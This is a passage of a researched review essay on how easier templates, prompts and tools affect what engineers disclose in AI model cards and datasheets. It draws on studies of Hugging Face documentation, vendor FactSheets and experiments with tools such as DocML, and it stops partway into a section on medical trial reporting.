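# How easier documentation changes what engineers disclose about AI models

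## What model documentation asks for, and what makes it hard to write

Model documentation is a written account of an artificial intelligence model or the data behind it. It covers what the model is for, how it was trained, how it did in tests and where it fails. Developers usually write it, and people who had no part in building the model depend on it. For example, a hospital that buys software to transcribe consultations cannot see the training data and will rarely have the staff to test the software on every kind of patient.

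Until the late 2010s, machine learning had no standard format for documenting models. Researchers then proposed several short templates, companies and model-sharing sites adopted them, and the European Union's AI Act now requires technical documentation for systems it classes as high-risk. Much of what readers most need is still missing from these documents, especially known failures and untested uses. A common remedy is to make the documents easier to write, with better templates, prompts, ready-made wording and drafts from language models. These tools can help engineers write more, but it is less clear that they lead engineers to disclose more of the problems they know about, because that depends on why the engineers left them out.

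### The documents and their readers

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record that accompanies a trained model. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are the groups of people, the equipment and the surroundings across which performance might differ, and the quantitative analyses should give separate results for them. The developer writes the card for readers ranging from other engineers to policymakers and the people the model affects. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data may be impossible to provide, and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Nobody has to check a card before it is published,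 so its accuracy depends on the developer.

Datasheets do a similar job for datasets. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A dataset's creators answer a set of questions for people who are deciding whether to use the data. The questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues advised creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, since a question may change what they do, and opposed automating the answers for the same reason. They worded the questions to discourage a bare yes or no, and stated that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

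McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) designed the data card for Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, they noted that the person who adds a dataset to the site may not have created it, and so may lack the information needed to fill in the card. Other community members can correct or extend the card later if they know more.

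Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, publish a longer document called a system card that covers the model, its safeguards and the product around it. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) places system cards among the formats that extended model and data cards to cover trustworthiness and deployment risks. The laboratory's staff write the card around the time of release for customers, researchers, journalists and governments. Outside testers sometimes contribute results, but the laboratory decides what to publish.

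A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The form comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where the operator writes the case and a regulator or independent assessor looks for flaws in it. Safety cases for AI models often have no such reviewer, and their main audience may be the developer's own managers.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. A user or staff member writes it for the team that has to fix the fault, or for a regulator where the law requires a report. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, found that teams increasingly record failures and users' complaints in internal databases. An investigator can at least compare an incident report with the system's logs.

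The AI Act goes furthest in providing for documentation to be checked. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and write it so that someone can assess compliance. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns both into a checklist, which starts with simple items such as the system's intended purpose, its version and the other software it interacts with.

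*A Second Set of Eyes* (2026), an interview study of experienced technical writers, describes how they coordinate a five-stage review of ordinary software documentation. Reviewers of AI documents often do much less. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has vendors of AI systems fill in a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coalition's reviewers mainly check whether the vendor has answered the questions, and leave each government to judge the answers.

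### What a good answer would be

Completeness is the share of requested items for which a vendor's document gives any information. If the card for an English speech-to-text model has the entry "Evaluation data: an internal test set", that entry counts towards completeness as much as a page of detail would.

A statement about a model is more specific when it applies to fewer other models of the same kind. For example, "The model gets 6% of words wrong on studio recordings and 17% on telephone calls" is specific because few other speech models will have both error rates.

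Candour means disclosing known facts that count against the model, including what nobody tested. A candid writer might say, "The model gets one word in three wrong for speakers with strong Glaswegian accents, and we have not tried it on children."

Boilerplate is text that fills a field but would fit almost any model unchanged, such as "Accuracy may vary with accent, background noise and recording quality." That is true of every speech recogniser, so a call centre in Glasgow learns nothing from it about a particular one. But because the sentence mentions accents, a hurried reader or a program that counts disclosures could wrongly count it as an admitted limitation.

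A specific sentence may also lack candour. For example, a writer who gives figures for studio and telephone audio may have picked them because they were good.

The 39 FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues scored on a three-point scale were more complete than informative. Vendors generally gave a relevant answer to each question, and 16 FactSheets earned the top score for describing the intended use and its limits. But 22 earned the lowest score for describing training data. One vendor said it had trained its models on "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", a description that could apply to many other models. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of them referred to a metric. Some named the word error rate, the standard measure of mistakes in transcription, without giving a number. Vendors wrote these FactSheets for potential customers, so the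 pattern may be worse than in documents that engineers write for each other.

### Where the hours go

Documentation friction is the combination of effort and exposure involved in disclosing a fact. Effort is the work of recalling what the team did, finding the record, testing what nobody has tested, and writing it all down. Exposure is what the writer can face once others read the disclosure, such as blame, legal liability, lost users, or another round of review.

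Interviews suggest that much of the effort of documenting a model goes into finding out what happened. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) draws on interviews with fourteen practitioners in the EU, including data scientists, engineers and compliance staff. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year putting the team's technical workflow into plain language for a 200-page compliance report. The same person would have had to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools" to trace a dataset from its source to the final model. The records people found often disagreed, because the code repository, the notebooks and the internal wiki each held a different version of events. Version-tracking software recorded what had changed but not why. Teams usually wrote model cards and datasheets after the fact, and these soon went out of date.

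Testing takes even more work. Several people Wang and Groth interviewed knew that good overall scores could hide sharp drops in performance for particular groups. Closing those gaps required new data or specialised evaluation pipelines, which were hard to justify with a delivery date to meet. Teams commonly used ad hoc scripts to test for bias. One engineer said that, if audited, they could provide evidence of last month's tests but not of what had happened at every step.

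Few sources report how many hours documentation takes. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives figures from a startup with about ten people in development, where Jarvers was also the governance officer. The firm was preparing for the AI Act, although its products did not count as high-risk. Confirming that users could tell when they were dealing with AI took two hours, because the notices already existed and someone only had to check them and record that. Diagrams of the system's architecture took about eight hours, because the officer had to interview three developers to get them right, and they met only part of Annex IV. A logging system, which records what the AI does so that the team can trace errors, took 32 person-hours to install. These are only three tasks at one small firm, but it is plausible that recording what is already visible takes the least time,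 gathering what colleagues know but haven't written down takes longer, and building a way to collect new information takes the longest.

The developers' attitude to each task depended on how useful it was to them as well as how many hours it took. They welcomed the logging system because customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete, and the team could now see what had happened. They rated the value of the technical documentation, beyond compliance, as "negligible". In a survey after a workshop on the Act, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources.

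AI teams already found documentation difficult before the AI Act. Nahar and Lewis (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* and found that most of their problems lay in four areas, one of which was documentation. Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* and concluded that organisations have to settle why, how and what to document before the practice will last. Other software teams have trouble with documentation too. The software developers in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted AI tools to keep their documentation accurate as the code changed.

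Deng and colleagues found that documentation has become more routine since about 2023, and that a few firms now count it in performance reviews. But they also found that nobody may be clearly responsible for it, that models change faster than their documents, and that practitioners fear it is becoming a box-ticking exercise. Of the 161 studies they reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know a good deal about what practitioners find burdensome but much less about what would change their behaviour.

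### The cost of having readers

Engineers sometimes leave out facts they already have, for reasons other than effort. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people on the vendors' side and ten in government. The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and vendors also expected that anything they wrote to an agency would be open to public-records requests. One warned that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would leave the firm's methods off the form because "that's our edge". Many treated the FactSheet as a showcase for the product, which gave them a reason not to admit its weaknesses.

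How hard the questions are to answer depends a great deal on who will read the answers. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that did its best and gave an imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". This is a single case, told by the customer, but the vendor's view of the reader had changed while the questions stayed the same.

Wang and Groth expected participants in their own study to hold back, so they promised anonymity, held informal conversations before most of the interviews, and asked about invented cases at other organisations. If engineers need that much reassurance to talk to a researcher who will remove their names, it is harder for them to be frank in a public model card with their company's name on it.

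Vendors leave some fields blank for a different reason. Many build on a model that another company trained and cannot find out what data went into it, so they could not describe the training data even if they had the time and wanted to.

### A rule of thumb

A simple rule helps to keep effort and exposure apart. Suppose that a writer discloses a fact when its benefit to the writer, B, exceeds the effort E plus the exposure R:

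B > E + R

This is a thinking aid, not a finding. The units are arbitrary, and engineers do not actually make this calculation. B might include a customer's trust, a better performance review, an avoided fine or a clear conscience. It excludes the reader's gains, however large, except to the extent that the writer cares about them.

The first of three facts about the imagined speech-recognition model is a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that engineers choose before training. Other engineers would like to know it, so B is 3. Someone has to find it in an old configuration file, so E is 4. Nobody will complain about a learning rate, so R is 0.

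The team also knows that the model fails on accented speech. B is again 3. The test result is on a colleague's laptop, so E is only 2. But customers may leave and journalists may call, so R is 5.

Finally, nobody has tested the model on emergency calls. To report its performance on them, the team would have to obtain recordings, pay people to transcribe them and compare the model's output with those transcripts. E might be 20 here, B is still 3, and R is 0, which is a generous assumption.

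Suppose that a better form saves the writer two units of effort on each fact.

| Fact | B | E + R with the old form | E + R with the easier form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter | 3 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Disclosed |
| Failure on accented speech | 3 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Still hidden |
| Performance on emergency calls | 3 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 18 + 0 = 18 | Still unknown |

With the easier form, the writer discloses the hyperparameter. The writer still leaves out the failure on accented speech, because the exposure (R) outweighs the benefit (B) even when disclosure takes no effort. That would change only if B were larger or R were smaller. The form makes little difference for the emergency calls, because the team has no test result to report and would have to pay for one.

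The sentence "We have not tested the model on emergency calls" takes seconds to write, but teams hold it back because it exposes them, as disclosing the failure on accented speech would. A reader who finds an empty field cannot tell whether the team doesn't know or is keeping quiet. Exposure can also give a team another reason to put off the test, since the test might reveal a failure that the team would then have to disclose or hide.

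The rule crudely treats the writer as one person. In a company, an engineer does the work, a lawyer worries about the legal risk, and the sales team may get the benefit. If nobody is responsible for the document, B may not go to anyone.

It also assumes that the writer can say nothing, but a compulsory field removes that option. The writer must then choose between answers. An honest entry under "limitations" scores 2 for effort and 5 for exposure. "Accuracy may vary with accent, background noise and recording quality" takes almost no effort to write and gets nobody into trouble. The stock phrase is the easiest and safest way to fill the field, and it leaves no blank for the reader to ask about.

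## What engineers disclose when documentation is left to them

The imagined speech team had to put something in its "limitations" field, but most developers don't have to. On Hugging Face, a model card is the README, the text file that introduces a project, and its author can leave it empty. The site supplies a template and advice but does not check what anyone writes. Its model cards therefore show what developers disclose when it is up to them, which provides a baseline for judging any easier form. The most detailed counts date from 2022 to 2024, when the site was much smaller, so they describe an earlier community.

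### Which sections developers fill in

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined every model on the site as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of the 74,970 models had a card, but those accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers used varied section headings, so the researchers' program searched both the headings and the text for keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, marked a section as covering environmental impact.

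| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The most common topic in the Training sections was hyperparameters, which are easy and safe to disclose. Limitations take more thought. Hugging Face's user research, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that developers had the most trouble writing the Limitations and Uses sections. Limitations are also more awkward to publish. Developers might leave the section empty because of the effort or the awkwardness, so the fill rates can't show how much each contributes.

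The gap widened as the share of cards with a Training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week and the share with a Limitations section fell by almost 0.3. Liang and colleagues interpreted this as an "increasing reluctance" to address limitations. It may also be that newer uploaders differed from earlier ones. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, and the analysis controlled for the type of model but not for who had uploaded it.

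The researchers also used software to group similar sentences by topic. Of the Limitations sections, 30% discussed problems with the data and 27% discussed problems with the model. Some of these sentences were useful, such as a warning that a summarising model might ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), but others were boilerplate, such as "may not generalize well for all use cases". For the 100 most downloaded models, about half of the Limitations sections covered each kind of problem, but 89% contained a disclaimer. A disclaimer that anyone who deploys the model is responsible for the risks, for example, protects the developer but doesn't tell users where the model fails.

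An automated search for headings may count sections that are empty. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) hand-sorted the sections of 378 cards randomly sampled from July 2022. About 52% of the cards had a section on intended use, but it was empty in 31% of all cards, so only about one card in five had any text there. In another 22% of cards, the text under "Model Details" did not match the heading. Only one card had a section on ethical considerations, and one had a section of caveats and recommendations. These figures are far below the 17.4% for limitations, probably because Lang Oreamuno and colleagues looked for the sections proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, whereas the keyword search counted the subject under any heading.

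### Reading the documents one at a time

For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues collected 132 documents: 50 Hugging Face cards, 24 model cards from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards. They had hoped to judge how well each document described its model, but their raters disagreed too much about what counted as clear or accurate. Instead, they turned Mitchell and colleagues' proposal into 22 yes/no questions about whether a document covered a topic at all, such as "Are ethical considerations discussed?"

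Even these questions needed several rounds of revision. Six raters tried the first version on ten documents, and the team rewrote the questions that had caused disagreement. On another 15 documents, the raters' agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The three hardest questions asked whether the document described the inputs the model was meant for, explained the properties of the training data, and made that data available. After more rewording, agreement on those three reached 0.73 on a further 15 documents. One member of the team then rated all 132 documents.

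Eighteen of the 22 items appeared in fewer than half of the documents. The four exceptions were the type of model, its date or version, its intended uses, and the inputs it was meant for. Only 32% of documents mentioned uses the model was unsuitable for. About 35% discussed ethics or bias at all, but fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave measurements of one.

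The Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. The site's template and the label "model card" made little visible difference. Companies and GitHub developers who chose to publish a model card covered more, but they may already have been more conscientious, or their employers may have required it.

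Under the rubric, a vague answer gets the same credit as a precise one. One developer described a model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used language model), and that was enough for a "yes" on the intended inputs. Readers could tell that the model was for Dutch text, but not whether it worked on tweets or transcribed speech. Nvidia also got a "yes" for PeopleNet, a model that detects people in images. In the model's card, Nvidia gave the exact image size and warned of poor results when a person was smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden, or in dim light. Bhat and colleagues noticed this difference as they read, but their scoring had no way to record it.

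The scores also did not measure whether an answer was true, since the raters read the documents without testing the models. The raters ignored most linked material. A third of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points, so a developer might have disclosed a failure there without getting credit for it. Bhat and colleagues reasonably argued that users should not have to search a research paper for that information, but ignoring the links means that a "no" does not prove a developer concealed anything.

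### Complete cards with few warnings

A complete dataset card may reveal little. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed the 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face that contained any text in March 2023. Another 6,578 datasets had an empty card. The site recommends five sections, and the researchers' program looked for their exact titles and for text underneath. It found all five for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets and 7.9% of the datasets that nobody had downloaded.

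One of the five sections, "Considerations for Using the Data", covers biases, social impact and other known limitations. It made up 2.1% of the text in the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, while descriptions of the data and its structure made up about 70%. Most of these cards would therefore count as complete if judged by the number of sections filled in, although they contained very little about what might go wrong. A short warning can still be enough if it is specific.

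Yang and colleagues also asked five people to rate 150 of the cards on seven aspects, each scored out of five. The description of the dataset got the highest average score, 2.92, and guidance on using the dataset got the lowest, 1.14. The aspect most closely related to a card's overall rating was how comprehensive it seemed, and longer cards seemed more comprehensive. None of the seven aspects dealt specifically with limitations, so a tool that lengthened the cards might well improve ratings like these even if the cards disclosed no more limitations than before.

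Long model cards also take little time to write. For their study of model cards, Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. On average, each card took about 40 minutes and came to almost 600 words, three times the average for the site. The employee had a background in AI research but presumably had not built most of these models, and so would not have known about problems the developers had noticed but not disclosed.

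### What users still had to ask

Researchers can also start with what readers want to know. Each model on Hugging Face has a discussion page where users can ask its developers questions. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer collected 11,278 discussions that contained questions, up to January 2024. Nearly a third had received no reply.

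They took a random sample of these discussions, which yielded 419 questions, and looked for the place in Mitchell and colleagues' template where each answer would belong. They found one for 178 questions, or 42.5%, and concluded that a card following the template would have answered them. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the developer knew the answer and gave it. A developer can fill in a form without giving a useful answer, as the vendor that described its training data as "diverse, open-source datasets" did. For 22 of the questions, the card or something attached to it already contained the answer.

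Half of the 178 questions belonged under "Model Details", with users asking about the training procedure, the licence and the type of model. Almost every card in Lang Oreamuno and colleagues' sample had that section, so a section can be present on most cards and still leave out what its readers need.

Most of the questions that did not fit the template were practical. Eighty-two were about how to use the model, and 19 were about the memory or hardware it needed. Toma and colleagues suggest adding sections for both. An easier form should help engineers provide this information, since instructions for loading a model take some effort to write but rarely get anyone into trouble.

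No question in the sample belonged under ethical considerations or caveats, but people may still need those sections. Those who post on these pages are mostly trying to get a model running, and patients whose consultations a model transcribes are unlikely to be among them. Users are also unlikely to ask about a failure they have no reason to suspect. If developers wrote only what users asked for, they could produce very helpful cards while disclosing little about a model's risks and failures.

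### Newer counts and weighted scores

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 differ widely on how often developers discuss safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had what it called safety-specific fields, identified by searching for keywords from a US government list of AI risks. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found a safety-risk assessment for only 9.8%.

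Some of the gap comes from the choice of models, and some from the methods. A keyword search can count a sentence as empty as "may generate harmful content", and Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections consisted of such warnings, with no account of what the developers had tested or how the model had failed. They also found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card said about safety. The developer mattered more. Google's and Meta's cards, for example, used more of the keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. This need not conflict with the earlier finding that popular models have fuller cards. It may be that well-known models have much fuller documentation than obscure ones, but that differences among the well-known ones come mainly from each company's habits.

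Erfan and colleagues used a program that reads a model's repository and produces a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into the model. It found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a named dataset for 39.4%. The first figure is close to the 17.4% from 2022, but the methods and sets of models differed too much to show that nothing had changed. The program found limitations for 49% of models with both a named dataset and a link to a research paper, compared with 7% of models with neither. People who have written a paper may already have a paragraph on limitations that they can reuse, or they may be more used to admitting limitations.

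The program also gives each model a score out of 100. The average was 54, but much of that has little to do with what the developer disclosed. Every model earned the full 20 points for basic fields such as a serial number and the version of the file format. The average model earned about six of the 30 points available for fields drawn from the model card. No model scored below 46.6, so a developer who wrote almost nothing could still get nearly half the points.

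The program found a description for almost every model, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.22%, contained more than placeholder text. The program may have missed some information that developers did provide. It found no statement of intended use and no performance metric for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may have affected which fields it found.

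A better scheme would give more credit for the information that matters most. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) assign 25% of their score to safety evaluations and 20% to critical risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They assign 7% to training data and 3% to uses for which the model is unsuitable. For each item, a program searches public sources, and three language models label what it finds as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" by majority vote. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

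The highest-scoring developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, got about 80%, and most of the others got less than 60%. The models scored especially low on deception, which is worth four points per model. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 possible points. But some were vision models, for which a test of deception may make little sense.

The weights make only a modest difference to scores. A developer who gives full details of a model's design, data, inputs, outputs and uses, but omits every item on risks, safety tests and mitigation, gets 51 points out of 100, compared with 58 if all 36 items counted equally. The three labels probably do more to separate good documents from bad ones, because they distinguish a real account of a safety test from a passing mention. In a separate sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, Mamirov and colleagues found that about 65% mentioned safety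 evaluation, often superficially, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports that about 85% of 64,116 cards with a section on risk contained no substantive information about it.

Companies that know how a score is weighted can write their documentation to raise it. Mamirov and colleagues accept this, but expect that demanding detail and comparing companies will make it harder. Changes to a scoring scheme can also make its results hard to compare over time. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of companies that develop large models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index added questions about data and monitoring, and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The fall may therefore reflect a harder test and a different set of companies as well as less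 openness.

### How the measures treat a false answer

Suppose the team with the speech-recognition model could put any of three sentences under "Limitations". The stock sentence is about accent, noise and recording quality. The candid one reports the errors on Glaswegian accents and the lack of tests on children. The false one is "We tested the model on 40 British accents and found no accent with more than 7% of words wrong." The measures would probably treat them as follows.

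| Measure | Stock answer | Candid answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search for limitations | Present | Present | Present |
| Yes/no question on whether the card discusses limitations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of words | 10 | 22 | 19 |
| Absent, mentioned or detailed | Mentioned | Detailed | Detailed |
| A Glasgow call centre's question about local accents | Unanswered | Answered | Wrongly answered |

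The keyword search and the yes/no question measure only presence, so all three sentences would get the same result. The candid answer scores highest on word count only because it happens to be the longest. The three-level label captures something closer to specificity, but the false answer would score as high on it as the candid one. Starting from a user's question is the best guide to usefulness, although Toma and colleagues checked only whether the template had a place for the answer.

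To find out which sentence is true, someone has to run the model on Glaswegian speech. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what others got when they used the models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a format for reporting tests of language models, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous test. The format's own completeness score leaves out the free-text field for limitations. That field is the only place to report contamination (test questions leaking into the training data), so a developer who discloses it gets no credit.

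Even testing the model would not show whether its developer was candid, because a developer can be wrong about a model without hiding anything. A researcher would also need to know what the developer knew. They could compare the model card with the team's internal test results, or give engineers a model with a known flaw and see whether they report it.

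## Prompts and checklists placed in the writer's path

Engineers often leave a fact out of a model card because it doesn't occur to them. The rule B > E + R describes a writer who is already considering whether to include a fact. A prompt is a heading, question or reminder that a tool displays at the place where the answer belongs. It brings the topic to mind before the writer reaches that decision.

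For the imagined speech-recognition team, a prompt might appear beside the test results: "Which speakers did you test, and which did you leave out?" A line underneath could explain that this covers age, accent and speech impairments, with a link to a good answer on another model's card. The engineer already has the results open, so the figures are easy to find. The explanation makes the question clear, and the example shows how much detail is enough. If the prompt comes early, the team may still have time to run a missing test. The prompt doesn't change the team's exposure, though, because the same people will read the card.

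A checklist can cover the same topics as prompts, but writers usually get it after they finish writing and use it to see whether the document addresses each one.

### A panel beside the code

Bhat and colleagues, who audited the 132 documents, also built and tested a prompting tool called DocML. Many data scientists work in computational notebooks, which are files that mix runnable code with written notes. DocML adds a panel to the notebook program JupyterLab that shows the sections of a model card. Hovering over a section's title brings up a short description, and links beside the title lead to good examples. When the user exports the card, DocML lists any empty sections. It also links sections of the card to the code they describe, so someone checking the account of data cleaning, for instance, can jump to the relevant lines.

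The experiment had 16 participants, all of whom had shared at least one model before. Bhat and colleagues randomly assigned eight to use DocML and eight to use an ordinary notebook. Everyone received a notebook and a poor model card with only a few sections. The card contradicted the notebook on the software library, the hyperparameters and the description of the data's features. Nobody told the participants about these planted errors. In the first task, they chose between two models and completed the card for their choice. In the second, they built a new model from different features of the same data and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

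Three of the eight DocML users wrote about ethical considerations, while none of the participants without the tool did. One of the three listed the sensitive features the model used and discussed how the model might affect two groups of people. The other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. Participants without the tool mostly added information about evaluation, and five of them edited the section on hyperparameters. Six of the DocML users read the section descriptions, particularly those on factors, fairness and caveats.

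These numbers are very small. If three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics whatever software they used, random assignment would have put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. One of the three had a technical problem and could not open DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool can't explain much of what that person wrote. Without that participant, the chance rises to one in five.

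DocML's users tended to add fewer new sections than the group without it. Together they corrected nine of 24 planted errors, while the other group corrected ten of 24. Reading about fairness or linking text to code probably left DocML's users less time to check the rest of the card. The tool was better at keeping documents consistent. Six of the eight people without it corrected the model card but left the old text in the notebook. DocML stores the card's text inside the notebook, and six of its eight users avoided this mismatch.

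Bhat and colleagues had told both groups about model cards in a survey before the tasks. They acknowledge that the experiment therefore could not properly test whether the tool's nudges remind people of topics they would otherwise neglect. It instead compared people who could see the descriptions while writing with people who had only heard about model cards beforehand. The second group wrote about performance even though they knew that model cards should cover ethics.

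The participants also risked nothing by being candid, because the model was not theirs and no customer would read the card. Anyone could see from the notebook that the model used race, so recording it took only some attention. The experiment offers weak evidence that prompts help when the obstacle is effort, and no evidence on whether engineers would use the same panel to publish their own model's failures.

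Seven of the eight DocML users valued having the template in front of them during development, but they also wanted to rename and reorder its sections. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, fourteen practitioners at a large technology company answered questions from a datasheet and similarly wanted documentation that would adapt to their circumstances and fit into their existing work. That flexibility would make a tool more pleasant to use, but a team that can delete headings may delete the most awkward one first.

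### Noticing a problem and mentioning it

An engineer may notice a problem and not bring it up. The difference between noticing and speaking up matters in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020), a dissertation that tested whether datasheets help the people who read them. Its 23 participants, mostly engineers and students, did not write any documentation.

Boyd gave them all the same assignment. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces in its stores, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. The participants received 171 photographs, described as a sample of the training data. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven participants, selected at random, also got a datasheet, which listed the imbalance in its ethics section. Another section included the fact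 that the people in the photographs had not necessarily consented, but did not label this an ethical issue. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they planned their approach. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions and ending by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
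|---|---|---|
| While working on the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. Chance would produce a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour about one time in seven. The details of the sessions are more persuasive than the totals. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet without encouragement, and four of them raised their first issue while reading it. The eleventh did not read it and was the only one in the group who never mentioned an issue.

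Another participant had been dismissing answers as irrelevant, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The answer was no. "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the participant said, and began to think beyond the technical task. The datasheet author's one-word admission that nobody had done this analysis changed how the participant saw the project, which a blank field probably would not have done.

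Everyone without a datasheet named at least one issue by the end of the interview, but five did so only when Boyd asked directly. Some may not have thought about ethics until then, while others may have noticed a problem earlier and assumed it was outside the task. Boyd accepts that people with and without datasheets may have noticed problems equally often and differed only in what they mentioned. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

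A plain question drew out concerns that people had not volunteered, which is encouraging for documentation. Boyd suggests that employers ask such questions at irregular intervals, because a question asked at every meeting may eventually get a habitual "no". Asking will do less for engineers who already have a concern but are afraid to raise it. One participant said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job." Several participants wanted to consult the company's lawyers or an independent ethics body, which might protect them in a way that a prompt does not.

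### What followed Hugging Face's writing tool

In December 2022, Hugging Face released a tool for writing model cards, along with an updated template and a guidebook. The site hosts so many models that the release could have been a much larger test of whether easier documentation changes what engineers disclose than any laboratory study.

Schölzel (2024), in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, followed the history of model cards up to the end of September 2023 for models with at least three user "likes". Cards became longer from about the middle of 2023, and Schölzel wrote that this "may (or may not)" have been due to the new tool and its accompanying material. The share of cards with a heading that mentioned risk, bias, limitations, safety or ethics rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over three years.

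The tool didn't exist for most of those three years, so it can't explain the whole rise. It could have contributed to the later part, but so could other changes. Activity on the site increased markedly in autumn 2022, around the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion and shortly before ChatGPT, and the developers who arrived then may have had different habits. Developers also rarely revised a finished card, so any effect would have come mainly from new models, which are the most likely to differ from earlier ones in other ways.

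The sample is another difficulty because Schölzel chose the models by the likes they had collected by November 2023, and found that models with longer cards or a section on risk tended to have more likes. Popularity may have led developers to write more, or fuller cards may have attracted users, and Schölzel does not claim to know which. The analysis also counted headings, and the new template may have added some that developers left empty.

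A researcher measuring the tool's effect would at least need to know which cards developers wrote with it. By September 2025, Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool* page had 116 likes, which is a poor guide to how many people used it. Hugging Face could have learned much more by offering the tool to a random half of new uploaders and comparing their cards with the other half's.

### A writing aid for medical trials

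Medical researchers have run experiments of this kind. Their equivalent of the model card template is CONSORT, a list of the minimum information that a report of a randomised clinical trial should contain. By 2015, 585 journals had endorsed it, but many reports still omitted basic facts, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments.

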